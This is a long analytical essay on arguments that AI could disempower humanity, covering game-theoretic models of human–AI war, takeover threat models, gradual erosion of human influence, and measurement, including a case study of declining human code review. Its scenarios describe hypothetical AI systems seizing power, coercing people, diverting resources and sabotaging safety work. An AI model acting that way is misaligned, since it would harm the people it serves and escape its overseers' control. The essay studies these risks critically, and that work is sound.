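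The argument that an AI would have reason to kill people works only if people have lost their relevance and the AI either wants a great deal or is weak enough to still fear them. An AI with modest needs and nothing to fear might have no reason to keep people alive, but also no obvious reason to kill them.

### Force or trade

Barnett expects AI systems to trade and compromise with people instead of fighting them. He points out that large countries have their own goals, but most don't try to conquer the world. He attributes this mainly to the losses war would bring. He also doesn't think that being clever or well armed ensures victory, since the first person with a gun has an advantage only until others have guns too. By the time one AI system could defeat today's world, it might face many others with a stake in keeping the peace.

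Dung replied that a single, well-coordinated agent would probably try to take control if it was powerful enough and cared nothing for anyone else. Carlsmith's account of human ambition supports this. He writes that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People may therefore hold back from seeking power only because it is usually hard to get. Barnett could accept this and still doubt that AI systems would be united enough to get it easily.

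Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, partly inspired by an online exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai, gives a more systematic answer. It applies a standard model in which two sides can either divide resources or fight over them. Suppose they dispute 100 units, the AI side has a 60% chance of winning everything, and each side would lose 5 units by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 55 units to the AI side and 35 to the humans. These add up to only 90, so any division that gives the AI side between 55 and 65 units is better for both than war.

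Barnett's case for compromise rests on reasoning of this kind. Goldstein accepts the model but argues that three causes of war would be especially strong between humans and AI:

- **Disagreement about who would win.** With Wei Dai's figures of 99% and 50% and the same costs, the AI side would demand at least 94 units and the humans at least 45, which is 139 units out of 100. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody has fought such a war before.
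- **Shifting power.** Suppose the AI side's chance will rise from 60% to 99% within a year. It can promise people 40 units, but a year later it could expect 94 from a war, so it would have reason to leave them no more than 6. If most of the benefit lies in later years, people who foresee this may prefer to fight now.
- **Lack of obvious limits.** Human enemies sometimes agree to spare each other's cities or civilians. AI systems may have neither, so the two sides might struggle to agree on limits that both would respect.

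Barnett accepts that war between humans and AI is possible but asks why it would be more likely than war between two groups of humans, given that at least one side would be more rational. Wei Dai answers that people can judge their chances in a human war from a long record of past wars, but they have no such record for wars with AI. He also doubts that an AI system could convince people it would keep a promise after it had grown stronger. Goldstein's proposed remedies, which include better measurement of AI capabilities and limits on how fast they grow, would help with both problems. His model also applies only when AI capability is in a middle range, because an AI far more powerful than people would have no reason to negotiate with them.

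Even a lasting peace might leave people with very little. If 100 units were at stake, and the AI side had a 99% chance of winning a war but would lose 1 unit by fighting, it would never need to offer people more than 2. In a rich enough economy, 2% might make everyone comfortable, but it might not be enough if the units were farmland. Barnett's argument is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would end in extinction, but a much weaker reason to expect people to keep their influence.

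Trade and compromise also protect people for different reasons. Trade depends on people's relevance, because they need to have something worth buying, while compromise requires only that they could do enough damage in a war to make a settlement preferable. People whose work had become worthless could therefore still get a settlement, as the rebels in Oman may have done.

Bales finds Barnett's kind of reply plausible, and adds that people might form alliances with some AI systems against others. But he cites research suggesting that although trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country depends less on any one partner. An economy with many AI systems might therefore be less peaceful than one with a single system. AI systems could also use trade to gain power over people, as critics say rich countries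 have done through international lending.

### If AI goals are modest

Modest goals would make the worst outcomes much less likely. An AI system whose only goal was to complete a few limited tasks would have little reason to take all of people's resources or to run civilisation. It would also have to accept a good chance of success instead of always trying to increase it. Otherwise, a system that only had to deliver a parcel might still seize the roads to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

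An AI system with limited goals could still dominate people in a milder way. It might have a use for some people's labour, or a reason to keep them away from a few technologies that threatened it. If domination requires only the ability to interfere, as Sparrow holds, then limited goals don't remove it at all, because that ability depends on a system's capabilities rather than its goals.

AI systems with small goals could also incapacitate and disenfranchise humans if there were enough of them. Bales compares them to locusts, which can strip a field although each eats very little. And if seizing control were easy, a coalition of such systems might agree to do so and use their power to serve all of their goals.

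People can lose their relevance whatever goals AI systems have. Software with no goal beyond unloading the next ship can still make dockers unnecessary.

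## What the gradual disempowerment argument relies on

The case for gradual disempowerment begins with software that does its job well and has no hostile aims. It has to show that institutions would stop serving people once they no longer needed people, whereas a takeover argument has to show that AI systems would seize power.

### Six claims and a chain of losses

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, divides the argument of Kulveit and colleagues into six claims, which run roughly as follows:

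1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are roughly aligned with human interests.
2. Voting, consumer demand and the systems' reliance on human work and thought keep them that way.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will be less aligned with human interests.
4. AI may outcompete people for key roles partly because it follows its instructions more ruthlessly, which could make the systems even less aligned.
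5. If one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow, as when powerful companies influence a government.
6. People could therefore lose power gradually and perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case could die out.

The claims describe a sequence of losses, and each step in it is a causal claim.

| Step | What falls | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people's work and thought | Relevance | AI does most jobs better or more cheaply, and employers and governments switch to it |
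| People's means of steering weaken | Influence and control | Votes and purchases lose force when nobody needs the voters and buyers |
| Economy, culture and state drift from what people want | Societal alignment | Nothing else keeps them on course, such as law, ownership or AI that represents people |
| People can't secure basic needs | Welfare | Those with resources won't provide, or necessities become too scarce to afford |
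| People can't reverse the process | Any prospect of recovery | No realistic way back remains |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step in such a chain needs its own argument, because evidence for one step doesn't establish the rest. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole chain would have only a 17% chance. The early steps would be serious losses even if the later ones never followed.

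### Why institutions might stop serving people

The first claim is easy to dispute, since economies and governments also produce wars and pollution. 80,000 Hours replies that the human population has nevertheless grown far larger, and people have become richer and live longer. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether societies are aligned enough even now to notice and correct their own drift. If they aren't, people have less to lose than the claim implies but are also less able to prevent further losses.

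*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a version of their paper for a machine-learning conference, distinguishes "explicit human control mechanisms (like voting and consumer choice)" from the alignment that comes from institutions' need for people. Suppose a government wants to evict 10,000 families illegally. Today it needs officials to list the families and police to carry out the evictions, and some of them would refuse or call a newspaper. Obedient AI agents would remove this obstacle without anyone repealing a law. In this example, relevance gives people influence almost by definition.

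The link is weaker for votes, because AI doesn't take away anyone's ballot. The argument also has to assume that elections lose force once a state no longer needs its voters, and the history of voting rights gives mixed support for that. *Position* (2026), an unrelated paper on taxing AI, cites rentier states as evidence, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is very hard to believe of Saudi Arabia or Oman, so the example doesn't support the assumption.

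Culture is the most disputed of the three systems. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but he expects people to keep shaping culture because they will have the money to choose what they consume. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what people want. He thinks, for example, that anonymous Twitter accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money influence Elon Musk's views. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems producing culture. Kulveit's example suggests that wealth does little to protect people from persuasion, but it doesn't show that culture would drift towards giving AI power, since those accounts post whatever earns their owners money.

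Another commenter compared AI writers to Voltaire, whom the French court read despite his attacks on its privileges because so few people were as witty. If AI made witty writing easy to create, groups that favoured human power could produce equally engaging work with 1% of the resources, and readers might prefer it. This is a good reply to the idea that whoever produces most of the culture will win the argument.

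Davidson does accept one point about culture: if machines did the work, a society could hold beliefs that were bad for people without falling behind its neighbours. So far, beliefs that stopped people from working or having children have tended to die out with the groups that held them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none now.

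The fifth claim, that decline in one system spreads to others, doesn't establish whether the systems will make each other worse or help keep each other serving people. Davidson asked why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't help each other stay that way. For example, a prosperous public can pay for good newspapers, which can expose corrupt officials. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the resistance that decline would provoke. One of the gradual disempowerment paper's authors replied to Davidson that the systems could as easily go wrong together, especially if people came to believe in handing power to AI as fast as possible. That is possible, but it needs an argument about which influences are stronger, and the fifth claim doesn't include one.

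### Lost welfare and lost potential

The paper makes two objections to a future in which people have lost influence. One is that they will live badly. Jedlička quotes the paper comparing people, in the extreme case, to "cattle in an industrial farm". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects people to hand over power voluntarily even if every AI system does what its user and developer want, and writes: "It is unlikely that humans survive it for long."

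This charge assumes that nobody with resources will provide for people who can no longer demand it. But providing for them might be cheap. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output. Someone objected that this was a very low bar, and that maintaining people's current standard of living would take about all of today's output. Both shares shrink as the economy grows, though. If output rose tenfold and prices stayed the same, feeding everyone would cost 0.1% of output and maintaining today's standard of living would cost 10%.

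The charge therefore relies on necessities becoming scarcer, as land might, or on competition putting those who pay for other people's necessities at a disadvantage. A company that supported people it didn't need would lose business to one that didn't support them. A government could remove that disadvantage by taxing every company equally, but it couldn't tax rival countries. A country that spent 10% of its output on its people might fall behind one that put everything into machines.

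The other charge is that losing influence would itself be a catastrophe, even if people lived well. In the conference version, Kulveit and colleagues warn of "an existential catastrophe through the permanent disempowerment of humanity". This charge rests on a comparison with what humanity could have made of the future, so it depends on the loss being permanent and on people, or AI acting for them, being able to use the future better than whatever replaces them would.

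80,000 Hours grants that some versions of gradual disempowerment "could look like a utopia", with people flourishing under benevolent AI. It worries more about a future that belongs to AI systems with no conscious experience, or to digital agents competing ruthlessly. Someone who expects AI systems to be conscious and live good lives may not think much of value would be lost.

Davidson tried to make the strongest case he could for the argument, and arrived at the second charge. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies whose systems don't seek power but are mildly misaligned. To compete, people have to use systems that give them a little of what they want and divert over 99% of resources to the systems' own purposes. People adopt beliefs that justify this, and prefer assistants that don't tell them what they are losing. Nobody dies, but from a human point of view almost all the resources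 of the universe go to waste. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He found it harder to imagine everyone dying, because people would see that coming and try hard to stop it.

The charge about potential is easier to defend in one respect, because people may do little to prevent a loss that doesn't hurt them. But it depends much more on contestable views about what the future is for.

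### Power for a few people or for nobody

Davidson mainly objects that if AI systems are aligned, a few people will keep power while everyone else loses it. He accepts that a state with no need for its citizens' work has less reason to serve them. He doesn't see how this would disempower the heads of the leading states and AI companies, who could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

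In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define the term in a way that fits the outcome he expects. AI enables "a single actor or small group of actors" to gain enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. One way this could become permanent is through what they call human redundancy, in which people lose the leverage that came from their work, spending, military service and cooperation with government. AI could also free rulers from depending on generals and senior officials, and company heads from depending on their boards.

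So the first steps towards a concentration of power may be the same as in Kulveit and colleagues' chain, but the outcomes differ in who is left in control. Stead and Hobbs's definition requires somebody to gain power, so it doesn't cover a world in which automated institutions pursue growth and no human can redirect them. It's also unclear whether the definition covers a possibility Davidson raises, in which an elite merely gets rich while markets make everyone else unnecessary. Stead and Hobbs think power does harm only when it is exercised in a way that disempowers others, and this elite might never set out to disempower anyone.

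Kulveit doubts that even the elite would be safe, because he thinks leaders mostly serve their institutions and expects AI systems to do the same. Replying to comments on the launch of his and his colleagues' paper, he imagined a leader asking a wise AI adviser how to avoid losing power. The adviser answered that the leader would need to reform the government radically, but that it couldn't legally help him destabilise the state and could offer mental health advice instead.

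Another reply in the thread describes a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first and others want national interests first, so it gets a confused mix of both. Factions keep fighting to edit the instructions, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently sidelined. This is a believable way an AI system could serve nobody's considered wishes. But one faction might also win, which would produce the concentration of power that Davidson expects.

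Leaders might also give up power knowingly. One of the paper's authors suggested that some would accept a hundred years of wealth and power even if their AI took over their domain afterwards. Davidson thought this would still involve misalignment, since a leader with an aligned AI could hand over to one that represented his interests. The author disagreed, because the leader would be getting what he chose.

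Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the argument still works if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants without terrible mistakes. He agrees that it fails if "aligned" means doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Even with the weaker meaning, Davidson would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

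I think Davidson has the stronger argument about whether leaders at the very top would lose power. Kulveit's examples show that leaders are constrained, but not that all of them would lose power. Whether some leaders keep power hardly matters to a nurse or a bus driver, who loses her leverage and any say in government either way. It matters more for prevention, because spreading control of AI among many people would help against a small ruling group but could make a competitive race harder to stop.

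### Whether shareholders would keep the surplus

A company run entirely by AI could still belong to its shareholders. A commenter on the launch pointed out that companies mostly serve their shareholders, even though shareholders seldom know what their companies are doing. Owners of AI-run companies should likewise get most of the surplus, and could spend it on art or on filling the world with happy lizards. The commenter asked how these owners would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues of AI gods.

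This is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it offers little reassurance to people who own few shares. Someone answering Davidson on Kulveit's behalf added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant noted that such rules would also keep out most AI systems, so they favour human insiders over everyone else. Depending on capital is also riskier than depending on wages, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

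Greenblatt's version of the objection concerns "single-single alignment", which means that one AI system does what one person wants. If this takes few resources to achieve, he expects shareholders and board members to ask their AI systems whether a proposed change would reduce their own power, and to vote against it if so. They wouldn't need to cooperate with anyone, because each would be protecting their own position.

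Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied with what he calls the law of conservation of wisdom. He argues that an AI that follows people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack, and they may prefer not to question a cherished belief. It also isn't enough for only some people to be wise. If half the decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half think this is stupid, the race continues.

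One of the paper's authors described the problem as a contest between two teams of humans and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same, but insists that its humans stay in charge. The author predicted that team A would win and that its humans would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt thought team B's handicap would be tiny if alignment was solved, because its AI could compete just as hard and hand the proceeds to its humans later. If alignment wasn't solved, he estimated the damage with a simple model. Two companies start level on average, but either may be up to three months ahead. Company B spends one month on safety, which has a 50% chance of working. It stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which happens a third of the time, so its chance of winning with AI it can trust is

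$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$$

compared with 1/2 if safety had cost nothing. That is a heavy loss, but Greenblatt attributes it to ordinary misalignment and to company A's indifference, rather than to institutions drifting away from people.

He also thinks human oversight would set people back once, whereas the author expects it to keep setting them back. The difference becomes large over time. Suppose people control 90 units of resources and independent AI systems control 10. If oversight uses up a tenth of people's resources once, their share falls to 89% and stays there as long as both sides then grow at the same rate. If oversight instead holds their growth to 20% a year while the AI systems' resources grow by 25%, their share falls to 54% after fifty years and 13% after a hundred. They would still be vastly richer than when they started, so a permanent handicap supports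 the charge about lost potential much better than the charge about lost welfare.

### Whether a slow process leaves time to respond

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is less urgent than an AI takeover, which might be too late to stop by the time it was obvious. People could watch gradual disempowerment happen, understand it better than anyone can now, and use AI to help them respond. He also doubts that mild misalignment would last for years while millions of AIs researched the problem. They would either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which is the familiar takeover threat.

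Jedlička's criticism strengthens this objection, because he expects people to fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He thinks today's threatened professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. But he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so their example is better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed.

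The early stages may not look like a problem to the people best able to stop them. 80,000 Hours describes a financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders, and politicians whose AI advisers help them win elections. These early adopters succeed, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy.

Having time helps only if people notice the problem while they still have leverage. Suppose relevance fell at a steady rate in the economy where it dropped from 60 units to 5 over twenty years. A general strike could have won a reform costing employers 10 units at any point in the first eighteen years. If workers noticed the problem only when living standards began to fall in year nineteen, it would be too late for a strike to win that reform. They might still have votes, but the two sides disagree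 about how much those would be worth by then.

Governments may also waste the time they have. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats short-sighted policy as one cause of the decline. Davidson would presumably reply that AI advisers could make governments more far-sighted, so the dispute again depends on whether leaders would listen to them.

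### How other structural arguments differ

Several other arguments also locate the danger in how institutions and AI systems interact, but they differ on what people lose first. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that AI will be very good at achieving goals people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but less good at achieving what they really want, such as fewer crimes. Society comes to pursue the measurable substitutes, and people gradually lose the ability to correct this. In this account people lose control first, and that could happen while everyone still had a job.

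Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classifies risks partly by who is responsible for them. In one of its stories, companies automate their management and trade mainly with one another, until they use up resources that people need to survive. No particular person or AI system is to blame. The story resembles the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but its outcome is more clearly a loss of welfare.

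In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk (2025), many smaller harms wear down a society's ability to recover. As Jedlička summarises it, these harms include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, and they combine until society collapses. This can happen without people first becoming irrelevant. Jedlička criticises this argument too for leaving out conflict and resistance.

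In 2026, David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, listed ten ways of thinking about the subject. Some are about relevance, such as companies replacing people with AI, or governments and firms never having cared about people for their own sake. Others are about competition. People may hand power to AI systems they don't trust, which Krueger compares to keeping a reckless policeman because he is the best on the force. He also lists the loss of human skills, which is a loss of agency, but says he doesn't fully understand how it would lead to total disempowerment.

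Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual losses could lead to collective ones even if people keep their skills. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the assistants distort their users' judgments but the teams still outperform people working alone, an increasing amount of important work will reflect values that people don't hold. This process begins with users losing autonomy, when they may still be essential to the work.

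| Argument | Loss in the premises | Loss in the conclusion | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Control, as measurable goals replace real ones | Influence over the future | Humanity |
| Critch and Russell's automated companies | Relevance and control | Welfare, up to extinction | Humanity |
| Kulveit and colleagues, first charge | Relevance, then influence and control | Welfare | Humanity |
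| Kulveit and colleagues, second charge | Relevance, then influence and control | Influence over the future, even if welfare holds | Humanity |
| Kasirzadeh | Control and some agency, through many smaller harms | Welfare, through collapse | Society as a whole |
| Davidson's alternative in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* | Relevance | Influence and control | Most people, while a few keep power |
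| Stead and Hobbs | Relevance, among other routes | Influence and control, permanently | The majority |
| *Position*, on taxing AI | Relevance | Control of the state, then welfare | Citizens |
| Sharma and colleagues | Autonomy of people working with AI | Control over what the economy and culture produce | Humanity |

The arguments that begin with relevance depend on AI doing nearly all the work that matters, so a large class of jobs that only humans could do would weaken them all. It would weaken Christiano's and Kasirzadeh's arguments much less. A police force, for example, could employ as many officers as ever and still focus on reducing the number of crimes reported rather than the number committed.

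## Choosing measures and checking a claim

The things researchers can easily count when they track disempowerment may not be what people have lost.

### Indicators proposed so far

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for each of their three systems. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. For culture, they would track how much of the widely consumed content is made by people. For the state, they would use the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, Krueger adds people's ability to predict what a system will do, their own reports of feeling disempowered, and tests for rubber-stamping.

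*The Delegation Divide* (2026) estimates how much work people could hand over to AI agents, using data on 433 occupations in 146 countries. Worldwide, the figure is 35.2% if partial delegation counts and 2.5% if only full delegation does.

| Indicator | Loss it tracks best | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Relative influence over the economy | People's own income may be rising, and they may still direct the AI |
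| Share of major corporate decisions made by AI | Control | Directors may still set the aims and reverse bad decisions |
| AI spending that nobody supervises | Control | The owner may have set a small budget and be able to withdraw it |
| Human-made share of widely consumed content | Relative influence over culture | A few human works may change the most minds |
| Number and depth of human–AI relationships | Agency or welfare | Some people may become more confident or less lonely |
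| Complexity of legislation | Control, through people's understanding of the law | Tax law was complicated long before AI, and AI can explain it |
| Effect of votes and other democratic mechanisms | Influence and control | Governments may do what voters want for other reasons |
| Ability to predict a system | Control | People can predict an eclipse but can't prevent it |
| Self-reports | Agency, as people experience it | People may feel more capable without being so |
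| Share of work that people could delegate to agents | Relevance, at some later date | Employers may not delegate it, or may still need people for the rest |

Sharma and colleagues' ratings of AI conversations could serve as another indicator, mainly of autonomy. In conversations users had rated, signs that someone had adopted a false belief became markedly more common from June 2025.

Some of Kulveit's co-authors want to go further and turn the argument into concrete questions that experts and forecasters could bet on. In August 2025, Duvenaud told Wiblin that Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index to do this. In July 2026, Metaculus listed indexes on the spread of AI, readiness for AGI and threats to American democracy, but none on disempowerment. Duvenaud had warned that the work would be hard because it requires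 defining what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it.

### Using AI and losing power

Krueger's main criticism is that measures of AI adoption don't separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. He points out that even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily have lost anything important. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that collects indicators of AI's influence over society, has this limitation because AI's influence could grow while people's influence grew too.

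AI companies' own figures are just as ambiguous. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. That person might study every line or hardly any. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

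Krueger contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI and picks from what it produces, which he thinks is more like curating. Both might use AI every day. A commenter on his post gave the example of a piano, which lets people compose music they could never work out with their voices alone. Software that edits sound waves directly can make any sound, but most people would find it much harder to compose with. One could compare tools by asking people to produce a specific tune or picture and measuring how close they get with and without each tool.

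Adding more indicators won't help if each is ambiguous. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he had once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases. A sharp fall in infections might mean that people had become too isolated to meet each other, or that public health had improved.

### What a single score hides

A Metaculus index combines forecasts on many questions into one number between −100 and 100, using weights its author chooses. An index of disempowerment built this way could give the same score to a country where people had lost their jobs and a country where people had lost the vote.

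The quantity $H$ in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has a similar weakness. It runs from 0 (no effective influence) to 1 (strong influence), and a value of 0.5 could describe a society in which everyone has a moderate say, or one in which half the people have a full say and the rest have none. The paper acknowledges that $H$ is not a calibrated scale and does not specify how influence is distributed. Even one of the five losses may need several measures. *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (Alkire, 2008) calls agency "inescapably plural in both concept and measurement".

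A combined score is less misleading if readers can take it apart. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) does this in an index of women's empowerment in agriculture, which has twelve equally weighted indicators. As IFPRI's *Pro WEAI Glossary* (2023) explains, the share of the disempowerment score that comes from indicator $j$ is

$$\frac{w_j h_j}{M_0}$$

where $w_j$ is the indicator's weight, $h_j$ is the proportion of people who count as disempowered and fall short on that indicator, and $M_0$ is the total score.

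Suppose we did the same with the five losses, giving each a weight of 1/5 and counting anyone with at least one loss as disempowered. In one town, 60% of people have lost only their relevance. In another, 30% have lost agency and 30% have lost welfare. Both towns score 0.12, but relevance accounts for all of the first town's score and none of the second's. Pensions might be enough to protect people in the first town, but they wouldn't restore anyone's agency in the second.

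Any index that adds up individuals' losses will miss some collective losses, such as an electorate's loss of control when officials falsify the vote count.

People may also manipulate an index once money or rights depend on it. Duvenaud gives the example of measuring whether more than 10% of GDP goes to humans while human–AI hybrids are demanding to be defined as human. If the definition were changed to include them, they might receive nearly all of the human share, and the measure would show no loss.

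### Low influence now and permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more useful for its distinction between $H$ and $Q$, the probability that people avoid permanent loss. Suppose one benefits ministry lets AI agents decide 95% of claims, but keeps 300 trained officials and can cancel the contract at a month's notice. A second ministry lets agents decide only 40%, but it has dismissed everyone who could train new staff, and the supplier owns its records. People have less influence over decisions at the first ministry, but a better chance of regaining it. A measure of AI adoption would still rank the first ministry as more worrying.

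$Q$ is an estimate that means little unless the forecaster specifies the period and the process that threatens people's influence. A low $Q$ doesn't prove that people have already lost their influence for good. Failure to recover it by a certain date doesn't prove this either, since they might recover it later. Showing that a loss is permanent requires explaining why people could no longer replace the system, change its objectives or take back authority over it.

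Past treatment is a poor guide to $Q$. Duvenaud compares people to a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal looks like evidence that the farmer wishes it well, until he kills it. Records of the turkey's weight would have shown its welfare improving all year, but its prospects depended on why the farmer was feeding it and whether it could leave.

### An audit of a company that doubled its output

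A software company is a good case for practising these distinctions. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. By April 2026 active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

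He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of it AI had caused.

Suppose someone cites this study as evidence that AI has disempowered the company's developers. The claim is about their work, and the natural baseline is early 2025.

| Loss | What He and colleagues found | What would help to settle it |
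|---|---|---|
| Agency | Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it | Who sets the goals, and how well developers work without AI |
| Influence | They submitted larger changes and about twice as many new features | How much the added code matters to users, and whether developers' choices shaped it |
| Control | Human review fell from 89% to 68% of pull requests, while AI review rose from about 19% to 84% | How many planted defects reviewers catch |
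| Relevance | No direct evidence | What stops when developers are away |
| Welfare | Work outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of activity | Pay, job security and satisfaction |

The evidence on control is the most worrying. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start of that period, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one roughly quadrupled, from 61 to about 245.

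This may not have done any harm. The proportion of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and AI-written code didn't seem to lead to extra bug fixes. But developers undo a change only when someone notices a problem. He and his colleagues accept that their measures could miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

Planted defects would give a better answer, though nobody knows how many the reviewers would have caught in early 2025. The company could make up for that missing baseline by randomly giving some reviewers their old workload and comparing their results with everyone else's. It should also plant mistakes that AI has made, because an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code.

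Reviewers also need to understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI laboratories, in which independent auditors pick a piece of work and the people responsible for it explain it without help from AI. Those people would need to know its design and behaviour thoroughly, but wouldn't have to explain what nobody in the field understands, such as why a model behaves as it does. If they failed, work on it would stop until they had fixed the problem. The proposal is new. A developer who can explain a program may still be too busy to correct it, so the company would also need to plant defects and check whether developers correct them.

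The developers may be losing skills, but the study didn't test for this. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which AI use left developers who were learning unfamiliar software worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. To check for this here, the company could ask developers to repair programs without AI. Comparing AI users with colleagues who never adopted it would be misleading, because early adopters were far more productive than other developers before they started using AI. It would be better to test the same people repeatedly, or to randomly assign some to work regularly without AI.

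It's also unclear who decides what to build. The technology officer set the target for output, but managers set targets long before AI. The developers' agency depends on whether they still choose their own approach to a problem or mostly accept what an agent proposes. He and colleagues had no records from the company's task tracker. With those records, an auditor could check whether a customer, a manager, a developer or an AI agent first suggested each of 200 new features, then do the same for features from 2024.

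Doubled output could mean that developers have become more relevant, because each is worth twice as much to the company, or less relevant, because the company needs only half as many. There is no sign so far that it is getting rid of them. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold and pull requests per developer 2.09-fold, so about 50% more people were submitting them. Some may have been managers who had returned to coding. AI also made little difference in the company's older code, where people who know its history may be harder to replace.

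The study therefore gives good evidence that people now check a much smaller share of the company's code, but it doesn't show that the developers have been disempowered in any of the five senses. The company could reverse the decline in checking by requiring human review again, if it accepted slower releases and its reviewers had kept their skills. The company is also a poor guide to other firms because it has a generous AI budget and many new projects.

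The chief technology officer got the requested result, but the number of merged pull requests did not show the problem with review. He et al. mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, but they found little sign that developers had gamed the target by splitting up their work. Even so, leaders who looked only at that number would have known less about their product than before.

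### A checklist for new claims

1. Whose loss is it, in which matters, and compared with what?
2. Which of the five have they lost? Replace "disempowered" with that word and see whether the evidence still supports the claim.
3. Does the evidence measure what people can do, or only how much they use AI? If it measures use, would the figures look any different if AI were empowering them?
4. Is the loss absolute, or only a smaller share of a growing total?
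5. Could a group have lost something that its members wouldn't notice individually, or the reverse?
6. Does anyone benefit from making the measure look better or worse?
7. If the claim moves from one loss to another, such as from jobs to political control, what evidence supports that step?
8. If the loss is supposed to be permanent, what would stop people from reversing it?
9. What finding would show that the claim is wrong, and has anyone looked for it?
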